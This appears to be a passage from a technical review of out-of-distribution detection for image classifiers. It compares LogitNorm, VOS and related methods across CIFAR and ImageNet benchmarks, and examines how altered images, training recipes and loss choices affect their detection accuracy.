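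The diffusion methods had mixed results on the four near-OOD tasks. Average AUROC was 93.47% for GCOS's headline runs, 91.97% for NCIS, 86.21% for VOS and 85.76% for Dream-OOD. Dream-OOD scored only 79.00% on the dog breeds, where a network trained without outliers reached 88.35%.

GCOS generates no pictures, but it takes longer when there are more classes. Making the outliers adds 36 milliseconds per batch for 10 classes, 380 milliseconds for 100 and 3.8 seconds for 1,000. With 100 classes and about 1,600 batches per epoch, this adds roughly ten minutes per epoch.

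### Too easy, too hard or too alike

Outliers that are too hard to separate from known inputs train the network to treat similar inputs as both known and unfamiliar. When Du, Sun and colleagues generated pictures from the midpoint between two class names, many still showed a known class, and detection was worse than with Dream-OOD. Blends of known objects had also failed in the original VOS tests. HamOS also starts from midpoints, but it moves away from them and rejects points too deep inside a class, which may explain why it avoids the same failure.

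Outliers can also be too easy. In Dream-OOD, a sampling variance of 0.03 worked well, while 0.2 produced pictures so unlike the known classes that they did little to tighten the boundary. NPOS also got worse at very high variance, but Tao and colleagues suspect that its outliers then overlap the known classes. The geometry suggests otherwise. In many dimensions, a random displacement $n$ is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two given features, so

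$$\|z + n - z'\|^2 \approx \|z - z'\|^2 + \|n\|^2$$

and a larger displacement takes the outlier farther from every known feature $z'$.

How far outliers can usefully be from the known classes probably depends on the inputs a detector will face. ARES deliberately moves its outliers away from the known classes and did very well, but all five of its test sets were far-OOD, so its results don't show that distant outliers would help a detector tell an unfamiliar dog breed from the breeds it was trained on.

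Researchers also disagree about which side of a class the outliers should be on. HamOS places them between neighbouring classes, whereas Karzanov and Detyniecki want them on the outer sides, where they don't interfere with the boundary between the classes. Both methods beat VOS in some tests, but neither paper compares the two directly.

It is plausible that outliers work less well when they are too alike, but this has been less well tested. In plots by Li and Zhang, NPOS outliers bunched together while HamOS outliers covered a wider area, and HamOS detected unfamiliar inputs better. But HamOS changed the outliers' positions as well as their variety, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Varied subject matter is clearly not enough by itself, because pictures made from the names of other classes included hundreds of genuinely unknown categories but gave the lowest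 AUROC of all the generated pictures on both datasets.

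## LogitNorm and VOS compared on the same tests

The LogitNorm and VOS papers both appeared in 2022 with Yixuan Li as a co-author, but neither compares the two methods. Each reports a clear gain over its own baseline on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues later trained the same network with both methods for the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. LogitNorm again did very well on CIFAR-10, but its results were mixed on datasets with more classes. VOS performed almost the same as an ordinary network using the energy score.

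### What each method trains, and what it costs

VOS trains the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect cross-entropy, so that energy separates training images from virtual outliers. LogitNorm's loss doesn't depend on the length of the logit vector, and the difference in length between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a side effect of training.

| | LogitNorm | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss acts on | Direction of the logit vector | Energy, in addition to cross-entropy |
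| Information about unfamiliar inputs | None | Artificial feature vectors around each class |
| Settings | Temperature $\tau$ | Outliers per class, queue size, loss weight, starting point |
| Extra work per training step | One vector length per image | A covariance estimate and 10,000 draws per class |
| Usual score at test time | Softmax confidence on the raw logits | Energy, or a probability computed from it |

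Neither method noticeably slows the classifier in use, because both scores need only the logits. The extra computation comes during training. LogitNorm adds almost none to a single run, but finding its temperature takes several runs. If Wei and colleagues searched their range in steps of 0.005, they had to train 11 networks.

VOS needs more computation and memory as the number of classes and the length of the feature vector grow. With ten classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, making 10,000 draws per class takes about 51 million random numbers per training step. With 200 classes, it takes about a billion. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, so each step needs 20 billion numbers, which would fill 82 GB of memory at four bytes each. Zhang and colleagues, who had two 24 GB graphics processors for their ImageNet training, report that VOS was infeasible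 with their resources.

An implementation can save memory by handling one class at a time, but it still has to make all the draws. For Gaussian features, the farthest of 10,000 draws always lies at nearly the same Mahalanobis distance, so scaling a single draw per class to that distance would produce practically the same outlier. The missing ImageNet result may therefore be due more to how VOS samples outliers than to the idea of training on them.

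### The original papers side by side

Both papers trained a Wide ResNet-40 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged their results over the same six OOD test sets. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent. The LogitNorm paper has no energy result for its DenseNet.

| Paper | Training and score | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 49.52 / 91.55 | 50.41 / 91.48 |
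| LogitNorm | Cross-entropy, energy | 26.82 / 93.07 | Not reported |
| LogitNorm | LogitNorm, softmax confidence | 15.65 / 96.91 | 18.57 / 96.16 |
| VOS | Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 51.05 / 90.90 | 48.73 / 92.46 |
| VOS | Cross-entropy, energy | 33.01 / 91.88 | 27.44 / 94.51 |
| VOS | VOS | 24.87 / 94.06 | 22.47 / 95.33 |

On the Wide ResNet, LogitNorm's AUROC is 2.9 points higher than that of VOS. LogitNorm also gained more over softmax confidence, 5.4 points against 3.2 for VOS. But energy is the better baseline for both, because it improves an ordinary network without retraining. LogitNorm gained 3.8 points over energy, and VOS gained 2.2. On the DenseNet, LogitNorm's lead over VOS is smaller, at 0.8 points.

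The original papers favour LogitNorm, but part of its lead could come from the training recipe. The LogitNorm networks trained for 200 epochs and the VOS classifiers for 100. The ordinary Wide ResNets in the two papers also performed differently. Their AUROCs are within 0.7 points of each other with softmax confidence, but 1.2 points apart with energy, and their FPR95 with energy differs by more than six points. Wei and colleagues' ordinary network had an FPR95 of 26.82% with energy, only two points worse than the network Du and colleagues trained with VOS.

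### One protocol for both

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and ran each method three times. They used each method's official code and settings wherever possible. For the full ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and ran each method once. They tested a method's officially released network if there was one, and otherwise fine-tuned an ordinary pre-trained network for 30 epochs. Wei and colleagues had tested LogitNorm only on the two CIFAR datasets, so the LogitNorm network for ImageNet was probably fine-tuned.

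The CIFAR benchmarks use the near-OOD and far-OOD sets listed earlier, with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as a fourth far-OOD set. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they show known classes. For both ImageNet benchmarks, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are Textures, iNaturalist (nature photographs) and OpenImage-O (a general collection).

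Zhang and colleagues also set aside images for choosing settings and picking the best saved version of each network. For CIFAR, they used 1,000 ID test images and OOD images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the tests.

The next table gives AUROC and classification accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the three runs. Softmax confidence and energy use the same ordinary networks.

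| Known classes | Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 95.06 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 95.06 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 87.70 ± 0.48 | 90.83 ± 0.92 | 94.31 ± 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 92.33 ± 0.08 | 96.74 ± 0.06 | 94.30 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 77.25 ± 0.10 |
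| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 77.25 ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS | 80.93 ± 0.29 | 81.32 ± 0.09 | 77.20 ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 78.47 ± 0.31 | 81.53 ± 1.26 | 76.34 ± 0.17 |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax confidence | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 86.37 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 86.37 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-200 | VOS | 82.51 ± 0.11 | 91.00 ± 0.28 | 86.23 ± 0.19 |
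| ImageNet-200 | LogitNorm | 82.66 ± 0.15 | 93.04 ± 0.21 | 86.04 ± 0.15 |
| ImageNet | Softmax confidence | 76.02 | 85.23 | 76.18 |
| ImageNet | Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 76.18 |
| ImageNet | VOS | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| ImageNet | LogitNorm | 74.62 | 91.54 | 76.45 |

Zhang and colleagues do not say which score they used for VOS. Both of the usual VOS scores rank inputs by energy as long as $\phi$ is increasing, so energy on an ordinary network is the natural comparison in either case.

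The benchmark paper also describes LogitNorm as "training and testing with normalized logit vectors", whereas Wei and colleagues normalise only in training. Normalising at test time should have made detection much worse, but LogitNorm's CIFAR-10 results in the benchmark are about as good as in the original paper. The description is therefore probably a mistake, and the benchmark probably tested LogitNorm correctly.

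### What the benchmark results mean

In five of its six comparisons with energy, VOS changed AUROC by less than 0.4 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. The exception was far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where VOS gained 1.6 points. That gain is well above the spread for either method, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to reconcile with the original paper. Du and colleagues reported a gain of 2.2 points over energy, but the benchmark shows a loss of 0.4 on far-OOD images. With a standard deviation of 0.92 for both methods, the uncertainty on that difference is about two points either way. A gain of one point is compatible with the benchmark, but a gain of 2.2 is unlikely under these conditions. A faulty reimplementation can't be ruled out, but Xuefeng Du, the first author of VOS, also co-authored the benchmark.

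LogitNorm's results depend much more on the dataset. The table shows how many AUROC points LogitNorm scores above or below each of the other methods, with the near-OOD figure first.

| Known classes | Against softmax confidence | Against energy | Against VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +4.3 / +6.0 | +4.8 / +5.5 | +4.6 / +5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.8 / +3.8 | −2.4 / +1.8 | −2.5 / +0.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | −0.7 / +2.9 | +0.2 / +2.2 | +0.2 / +2.0 |
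| ImageNet | −1.4 / +6.3 | −1.3 / +2.1 | VOS not run |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm does much better than VOS on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and its results hardly vary between runs. On CIFAR-100, VOS is 2.5 points better on near-OOD images, and the two are level on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm is two points better on far-OOD images but has no meaningful lead on near-OOD images.

LogitNorm scored higher than softmax confidence on far-OOD images in all four benchmarks, but lower on near-OOD images in three. The largest far-OOD gain, 6.3 points on the full ImageNet, partly reflects how weak softmax confidence is there. Scoring an ordinary network with energy instead gains 4.2 of those points without retraining.

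LogitNorm also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200, but raised it by 0.3 on the full ImageNet. VOS lowered accuracy about as much on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. A developer with a CIFAR-100 classifier would therefore lose some accuracy and some near-OOD detection with LogitNorm, and get no better far-OOD detection than with VOS.

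The difference between the near and far results fits the idea that LogitNorm produces a shorter logit vector when an image activates few of the features learned for the known classes. A house number activates few features of animals and vehicles, while an unfamiliar animal activates many, and it can share more features with the known classes when there are 100 or 200 of them.

Ding and colleagues' results for individual test sets add some support. They are for ELogitNorm, the LogitNorm variant that shows the same split on CIFAR-100. Compared with cross-entropy, ELogitNorm raised AUROC with softmax confidence by 14.2 points on MNIST and 10.1 on SVHN, but by only 0.8 on Textures and 1.9 on Places365. Most of the far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 therefore came from the two test sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN.

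In the same results, the near-OOD loss came from CIFAR-10, where ELogitNorm was 2.5 points worse than cross-entropy. On Tiny ImageNet it was 1.3 points better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of one larger image collection, so their images are similar in style but have different subjects. On ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm likewise lost 1.4 points on SSB-hard, which comes from the wider ImageNet collection, and gained 0.8 on NINCO. Perhaps normalised training makes a network more sensitive to differences in style than in subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because LogitNorm gained 4.3 points on near-OOD images when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, and half of the near-OOD test sets in that comparison come from the same collection as CIFAR-10.

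### Why the gains shrank

The choice of test sets explains much of the difference on CIFAR-100. The original six test sets included iSUN and two versions of LSUN, including the resized one with the processing artefacts. The benchmark uses none of these three. Wei and colleagues published results for each test set, so the gain can be split between these three and the other three. The table gives average AUROC for cross-entropy and then LogitNorm, both scored with softmax confidence.

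| OOD images | CIFAR-10 | Gain | CIFAR-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six sets | 91.55 / 96.91 | 5.4 | 75.10 / 85.73 | 10.6 |
| The two LSUN sets and iSUN | 94.05 / 98.34 | 4.3 | 74.11 / 88.71 | 14.6 |
| SVHN, Textures and Places365 | 89.04 / 95.47 | 6.4 | 76.09 / 82.76 | 6.7 |
| Benchmark far-OOD | 90.73 / 96.74 | 6.0 | 77.76 / 81.53 | 3.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the far-OOD gain did not shrink. The LSUN and iSUN images were already easy for an ordinary network to detect, so leaving them out makes LogitNorm's gain slightly larger. On CIFAR-100, leaving them out accounts for more than half of the fall, reducing the original gain from 10.6 points to 6.7. The benchmark's other changes reduce it to 3.8.

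A stronger baseline is one of those changes. In Ding and colleagues' breakdown, the benchmark's ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier averages 78.3% on SVHN, Textures and Places365, 2.2 points better than Wei and colleagues' ordinary network. The benchmark uses a different architecture and half as many epochs, but the published results don't separate their effects.

The temperature may matter too. For post-hoc scores, the benchmark can search for the best setting on each dataset using held-out images. For training methods, Zhang and colleagues kept the official settings where they existed, and Wei and colleagues had tuned $\tau$ on Gaussian noise with a different network. The effect of $\tau$ also depends on the number of classes. At $\tau = 0.04$, giving the correct class a probability of 99% requires a gap between its logit and the others that is 26% of the maximum possible with ten classes, 37%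 with 100 and 46% with 1,000. A value that suits CIFAR-10 may therefore be too strict or too lax for other datasets. ELogitNorm, which has no temperature, did better than LogitNorm on CIFAR-100 in both groups, although it differs in other ways as well.

Du and colleagues give only the average over the six sets for VOS, so its result can't be broken down in the same way. The change of network is one possible explanation. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and the Wide ResNet has 128, so with ten classes, 502 directions have no effect on the logits instead of 118. For Gaussian features, this lowers the best possible AUROC for distinguishing virtual outliers and ordinary feature vectors from about 75% to about 64%, so most of the outliers would produce logits like those of ordinary training examples.

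With 100 classes, the last layer uses up to 100 directions and the figure rises to about 88%, which fits the one clear gain for VOS in the benchmark. But on ImageNet-200 the figure would be about 96%, and VOS gained almost nothing. VOS seems to help only when the outliers can be separated, but separating them doesn't guarantee that real unfamiliar images will be easier to detect.

### Compared with ordinary networks and real outliers

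Post-hoc scores are an alternative to both LogitNorm and VOS that needs no retraining, and ASH is one of the strongest. It removes a large share of the activations in a late layer, simplifies the rest, and computes the score from what remains. The next table compares ASH with KNN, outlier exposure and rotation prediction, using near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC from the same benchmark. Rotation prediction is a training method in which the network also learns to recognise how far an image has been turned.

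| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |
| VOS | 87.70 / 90.83 | 80.93 / 81.32 | 82.51 / 91.00 | Not run |
| ASH, ordinary network | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| KNN, ordinary network | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
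| Rotation prediction | 92.68 / 96.62 | 76.43 / 88.40 | 81.59 / 92.56 | 76.52 / 90.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 / 96.00 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 84.84 / 89.02 | Not run |

On the full ImageNet, ASH on an ordinary network beats LogitNorm by 3.6 points on near-OOD images and 4.2 on far-OOD ones, and ASH doesn't change the classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH scores more than 17 points below LogitNorm and well below plain softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across more methods: training methods did best on the CIFAR datasets and post-hoc scores did best on ImageNet, though no method led everywhere. They suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger networks or longer training to work well on large datasets. This may explain LogitNorm's result on ImageNet, where it was only briefly fine-tuned, but on ImageNet-200 it was trained from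 the start and still trailed ASH on far-OOD images.

Some post-hoc scores are slow to compute. When Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images, softmax confidence added almost no time, but they list ASH, KNN and rotation prediction among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower. KNN also has to store the feature vectors of the training images. LogitNorm does its extra computation during training and still uses softmax confidence, the fastest score, at test time. This could matter for a system that has to process many images quickly.

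Rotation prediction matches LogitNorm even on CIFAR-10 and is almost seven points better on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. KNN on an ordinary network comes within 1.7 points of LogitNorm on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and it beats VOS on far-OOD images in all three benchmarks that include both KNN and VOS.

Outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, helped most with near-OOD images, where it beat LogitNorm by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, almost ten on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on ImageNet-200. This advantage depends on which outliers are used in training. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues used photographs from 597 ImageNet categories. None of these categories appears in the OOD tests, but the photographs closely resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, which look less like the training outliers, LogitNorm did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and about equally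 well on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure also did worse than softmax confidence on an ordinary network.

VOS is meant to provide a similar benefit without collecting any images. In object detection, it closed about three quarters of the gap between energy and outlier exposure. In the classification benchmark, it closed almost none of the gap on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, energy reached 87.58%, VOS 87.70% and outlier exposure 94.82%. The training outliers resembled the test images in both experiments, so that similarity doesn't explain why VOS fell much further behind in classification.

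Three other methods in the benchmark train on the same real outlier images, but LogitNorm had a higher AUROC than all three on CIFAR-10, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. How a method uses its outliers evidently matters as much as where they come from.

### Combining the two

Since LogitNorm changes the classification loss and VOS adds a separate term, a combined loss is easy to write down:

$$L = L_{\text{LogitNorm}} + \beta\, L_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

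The LogitNorm and VOS loss terms need not conflict. LogitNorm's gradient changes only the direction of the logit vector, whereas the energy's gradient, $-p$, usually has a component along that vector. If the logits average zero, $p \cdot f$ is never negative, because larger logits get larger probabilities. Lowering the energy of a training image then lengthens its logit vector, and raising the energy of an outlier shortens it. The VOS term would therefore train the length directly, whereas with LogitNorm alone the length depends on weight decay and incidental effects of training.

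VOS could still separate the two groups by shifting all the logits, as it does with cross-entropy. LogitNorm limits this for training images, because a shared shift changes the direction of the logit vector. For example, the average length of this vector for CIFAR-10 images is 1.48. If a ten-class vector of that length has a high logit for the correct class, nine equal lower ones and a sum of zero, then at $\tau = 0.04$, adding 1 to every logit leaves the correct class with a probability of 99.99% in the loss, so the loss barely rises. Adding 5 reduces the probability to 56%, which raises the loss much more.

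The position of the outliers is a bigger obstacle. In networks trained with LogitNorm, real unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors. Virtual outliers tend to have long ones. An outlier for class $k$ at Mahalanobis distance $d$ in a random direction has an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2 = \|\mu_k\|^2 + \frac{d^2}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is their total variance within a class. For an ordinary feature vector, $d^2/m$ averages 1. For a VOS outlier it is about 1.5 with 128 features and 1.25 with 512. The outliers therefore lie slightly farther from the origin than the known classes do, while the inputs they stand in for lie closer. Outliers placed between the class means and the origin would be a better match for a LogitNorm network.

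If the features hardly vary along some directions, as in the collapse that Ding and colleagues describe, the Gaussian samples hardly vary along them either, so the outliers would not cover unfamiliar inputs that differ in those directions. A combined method would also need a suitable test-time score. Even with a temperature adjusted for LogitNorm's short logits, energy reached an AUROC of 96.09% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.91% for softmax confidence. The method would also have to choose a temperature for the energy in its training loss, or rely on $\phi$ to rescale it.

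The NPOS experiments come close to combining the two methods. With VOS's Gaussian outliers on ImageNet-100, replacing cross-entropy with a normalised cosine loss raised AUROC by 1.1 points. Normalisation can therefore improve a network trained with virtual outliers. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with the normalised loss but without outliers, so it can't show whether the outliers add anything to the normalisation.

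NPOS pairs the normalised loss with its own outliers, and its benchmark results give little reason to expect a large gain from the pairing. NPOS beat LogitNorm on far-OOD images by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm was ahead in the other four comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.3 points.

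## When images, training recipes or models change

The comparisons so far mostly vary only the unfamiliar images. The known classes appear in clean photographs like the training images, and nearly all the classifiers are convolutional networks trained with a simple recipe. In practice, a lens may be dirty, or a developer may adopt a newer training recipe or replace the classifier with a large pretrained model. Any of these changes can affect the scores that LogitNorm and VOS depend on.

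### Known classes in altered images

A detector may flag a blurred photograph of a dog because it looks unlike the training photographs, even though it still shows a dog. In an example from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), zooming an image of an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but it lowered the image's familiarity ranking by 39.6% under ReAct and 38.4% under ViM, a post-hoc score that combines features and logits. More generally, modern detectors reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a new class when both kinds of image were about equally far from the training images.

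The full-spectrum test measures this weakness. Zhang and colleagues add three sets of images to the known side of the ImageNet benchmarks and leave the OOD images unchanged. ImageNet-C contains corruptions such as blur, ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, such as drawings, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. A detector that flags every change does badly because it rejects images whose classes it should recognise.

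On the full ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. Softmax confidence dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%, and even this figure hides how badly it handles the altered images. The known side has 45,000 original images and about 50,000 altered ones, and AUROC is an average over known images, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = \frac{45\,A_{\text{original}} + 50\,A_{\text{altered}}}{95}$$

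Solving for $A_{\text{altered}}$ gives about 47%, slightly below chance, so an altered picture of a known class looked less familiar than a picture of an unknown class more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues object to this behaviour because a person would not call a blurred dog something new, and because a classifier that declines to answer loses the benefit of having learned to recognise blurred dogs. But the ordinary network often misclassifies these images. Its accuracy was 76.18% on the original images and 54.35% on the original and altered images combined, which implies only about 35% on the altered ones. Flagging the altered images would often prevent a wrong answer, although the test counts every such flag as an error.

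VOS shows no sign of helping here. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which proposes a rival method called SONA, includes VOS in a full-spectrum test on ImageNet-200. The table shows the AUROC figures from this test beside the standard benchmark results, with near-OOD first.

| Method | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
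|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.34 / 90.13 | 54.35 / 66.11 |
| Energy | 82.50 / 90.86 | 50.51 / 64.59 |
| VOS | 82.51 / 91.00 | 50.14 / 64.44 |
| Outlier exposure | 84.84 / 89.02 | 56.58 / 60.80 |

VOS again performed almost exactly like the energy score on an ordinary network, and both were near chance on near-OOD images. The paper lists the same accuracy, 43.92%, for VOS and the ordinary network. Two separately trained networks would rarely match so closely, so at least that entry may be wrong. SONA, which edits training images with a diffusion model to make outliers, did best, at 58.22% and 70.69%.

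The way VOS places its outliers gives little reason to expect better results. The outliers surround the features of unaltered training images, and a blurred dog's features may well lie among them. The loss would then train the network to treat the blurred dog as unknown.

The SONA comparison does not include LogitNorm, but LogitNorm may carry a similar risk. It probably works because unfamiliar images activate few of the features learned for the known classes, and so get short logit vectors. A heavily blurred photo of a dog could get a short vector for the same reason, and nothing in LogitNorm's loss prevents this.

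Varying the training images is a more direct remedy. AugMix blends several distorted versions of each training image. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test on ImageNet, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66% with SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. With softmax confidence, it raised AUROC by only 2.4 points.

Someone may also alter an image to fool the system. Zhang and colleagues warn that an OOD detector gives attackers another component to target and that attacks can easily defeat existing detectors. LogitNorm trains only on ordinary images, and VOS adds only random feature vectors, so neither prepares a network for inputs designed to mislead it. Training on these adversarial inputs can make a classifier more robust, but it doesn't necessarily improve OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and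 Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Those trained on adversarial images made up most of the low-accuracy group, where detection tended to worsen as accuracy fell.

### Newer training recipes

Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained image models, offers two versions of many networks, one trained with an older recipe and one with a newer recipe. The newer ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet images more accurately, but most scores are much worse at detecting unfamiliar images with it. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) traced the decline to two parts of the newer recipe, label smoothing and mixup. Random erasing, colour changes, longer training and the other additions had little effect.

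Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over all classes. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. Both reduce the pressure to raise the largest logit.

In the pedestrian example, logits of 2, 5 and 1 give pedestrian a probability of 93.6%. Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 100%, so training still raises the pedestrian logit. With label smoothing at the usual strength of 10% and three classes, the target is 93.3%, so training lowers that logit slightly.

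Smaller logits do not harm detection by themselves, because a uniform reduction leaves the ranking unchanged. But Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup reduced the largest logits of known images by a greater fraction than those of unfamiliar ones. Call these fractions $r_{\text{ID}}$ and $r_{\text{OOD}}$. If they were the same for all inputs in each group, a known image with largest logit $s_{\text{ID}}$ would still outrank an unfamiliar one only if

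$$s_{\text{ID}} \ge \frac{1-r_{\text{OOD}}}{1-r_{\text{ID}}}\, s_{\text{OOD}}$$

Suppose a familiar image's largest logit is 10 and an unfamiliar image's is 8. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the unfamiliar image now looks like the more familiar of the two.

The same reasoning fits LogitNorm, which reduced the average length of the logit vectors by 96% for house numbers and 88% for CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is only rough because these figures are based on average lengths rather than largest logits.

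AugDelete, Xiong and colleagues' remedy for an existing network, keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features.

| | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe with AugDelete |
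|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |
| Classification accuracy | 76.18% | 80.92% | 80.31% |

Retraining the last layer restored the AUROC of the largest logit while keeping most of the extra accuracy. It only partly restored FPR95, which had risen from 53.02% with the older recipe to 84.75% with the newer one and fell to 63.11% after retraining. KNN's results hardly changed under the newer recipe, since it uses features rather than logits. Retraining on only a tenth of the training images already brought a large improvement.

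These results matter for VOS because energy is a smooth version of the largest logit. If VOS were added to the newer recipe, its loss term would push energies apart while label smoothing and mixup would bring them closer together. With LogitNorm, label smoothing would act only on the direction of the logit vector, so the explanation based on the largest logit doesn't directly apply.

For networks trained from scratch, Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise, which drops label smoothing and uses mixup's blended images as mild artificial outliers. Blends of known objects had harmed the detector when Du and colleagues tried them in place of virtual outliers. AugRevise adds a milder loss, which trains the network to give an even blend half the original image's sum of exponentiated logits, an energy difference of about 0.69. The target difference is smaller for less even blends.

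With softmax confidence, AugRevise beat LogitNorm by 82.50% to 80.00% on CIFAR-100 and by 84.78% to 83.08% on ImageNet, and nearly tied with it on ImageNet-200. The LogitNorm figures exactly match the averages and accuracies of the OpenOOD benchmark, so they probably come from the networks trained for that benchmark with the older recipe. The comparison therefore doesn't show how LogitNorm performs with newer augmentations. The main comparison also omits T2FNorm, the variant that normalises features.

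Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern across many more recipes. They applied 21 post-hoc scores to each of their 56 networks. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then to decline slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so accuracy predicted detection poorly in both ranges.

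The match between training recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the recipe or the score did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar image accounted for more, at 34%. Krumpl and colleagues excluded networks trained specifically for OOD detection, so their study doesn't test LogitNorm or VOS. But a gain measured with one recipe and one score, as in most tests of the two methods, may not carry over to another combination.

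Zhang and colleagues had found VOS infeasible on the full ImageNet, but the SONA paper reports that it achieved an AUROC of 78.26% on near-OOD images and 91.21% on far-OOD ones there, compared with 75.89% and 89.47% for energy. That would be one of VOS's clearest gains in classification. But the VOS network was also almost a percentage point more accurate than the ordinary one, whereas VOS had slightly lowered accuracy in all three of the benchmark's smaller tests, so the two networks' training may have differed in more than the use of virtual outliers.

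### How much the loss matters under one recipe

Keeping the training recipe fixed makes it easier to see what the loss contributes. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks under the OpenOOD protocol, with five runs for each of four general-purpose losses. Prototype loss draws each image's features towards a centre for its class. Average-precision loss trains the network to rank a class's images above all others, and triplet loss places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

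| Known classes | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Average precision | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.23 / 90.98 | 87.87 / 91.28 | 88.80 / 92.34 | 88.85 / 92.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 76.95 / 80.50 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.54 / 91.16 | 80.78 / 89.73 | 82.47 / 90.54 | 74.44 / 84.70 |

On CIFAR-10, the four ordinary losses differed by no more than 1.4 points. With the same kind of network, LogitNorm's benchmark results were more than three points above the best of the four on near-OOD images and more than four points above it on far-OOD images, well above the differences among the ordinary losses.

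On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, cross-entropy was the most reliable of the four, and it looks stronger against LogitNorm than it did in the original benchmark. There, cross-entropy with softmax confidence was 3.8 points below LogitNorm on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Genç and colleagues tuned the learning rate and scored the network by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which reflects how evenly they spread over the classes. Their result of 80.46% is only 1.1 points below LogitNorm's, a gap smaller than LogitNorm's standard deviation across runs. On ImageNet-200, using their baseline reduces LogitNorm's far-OOD lead from 2.9 points to 1.9.

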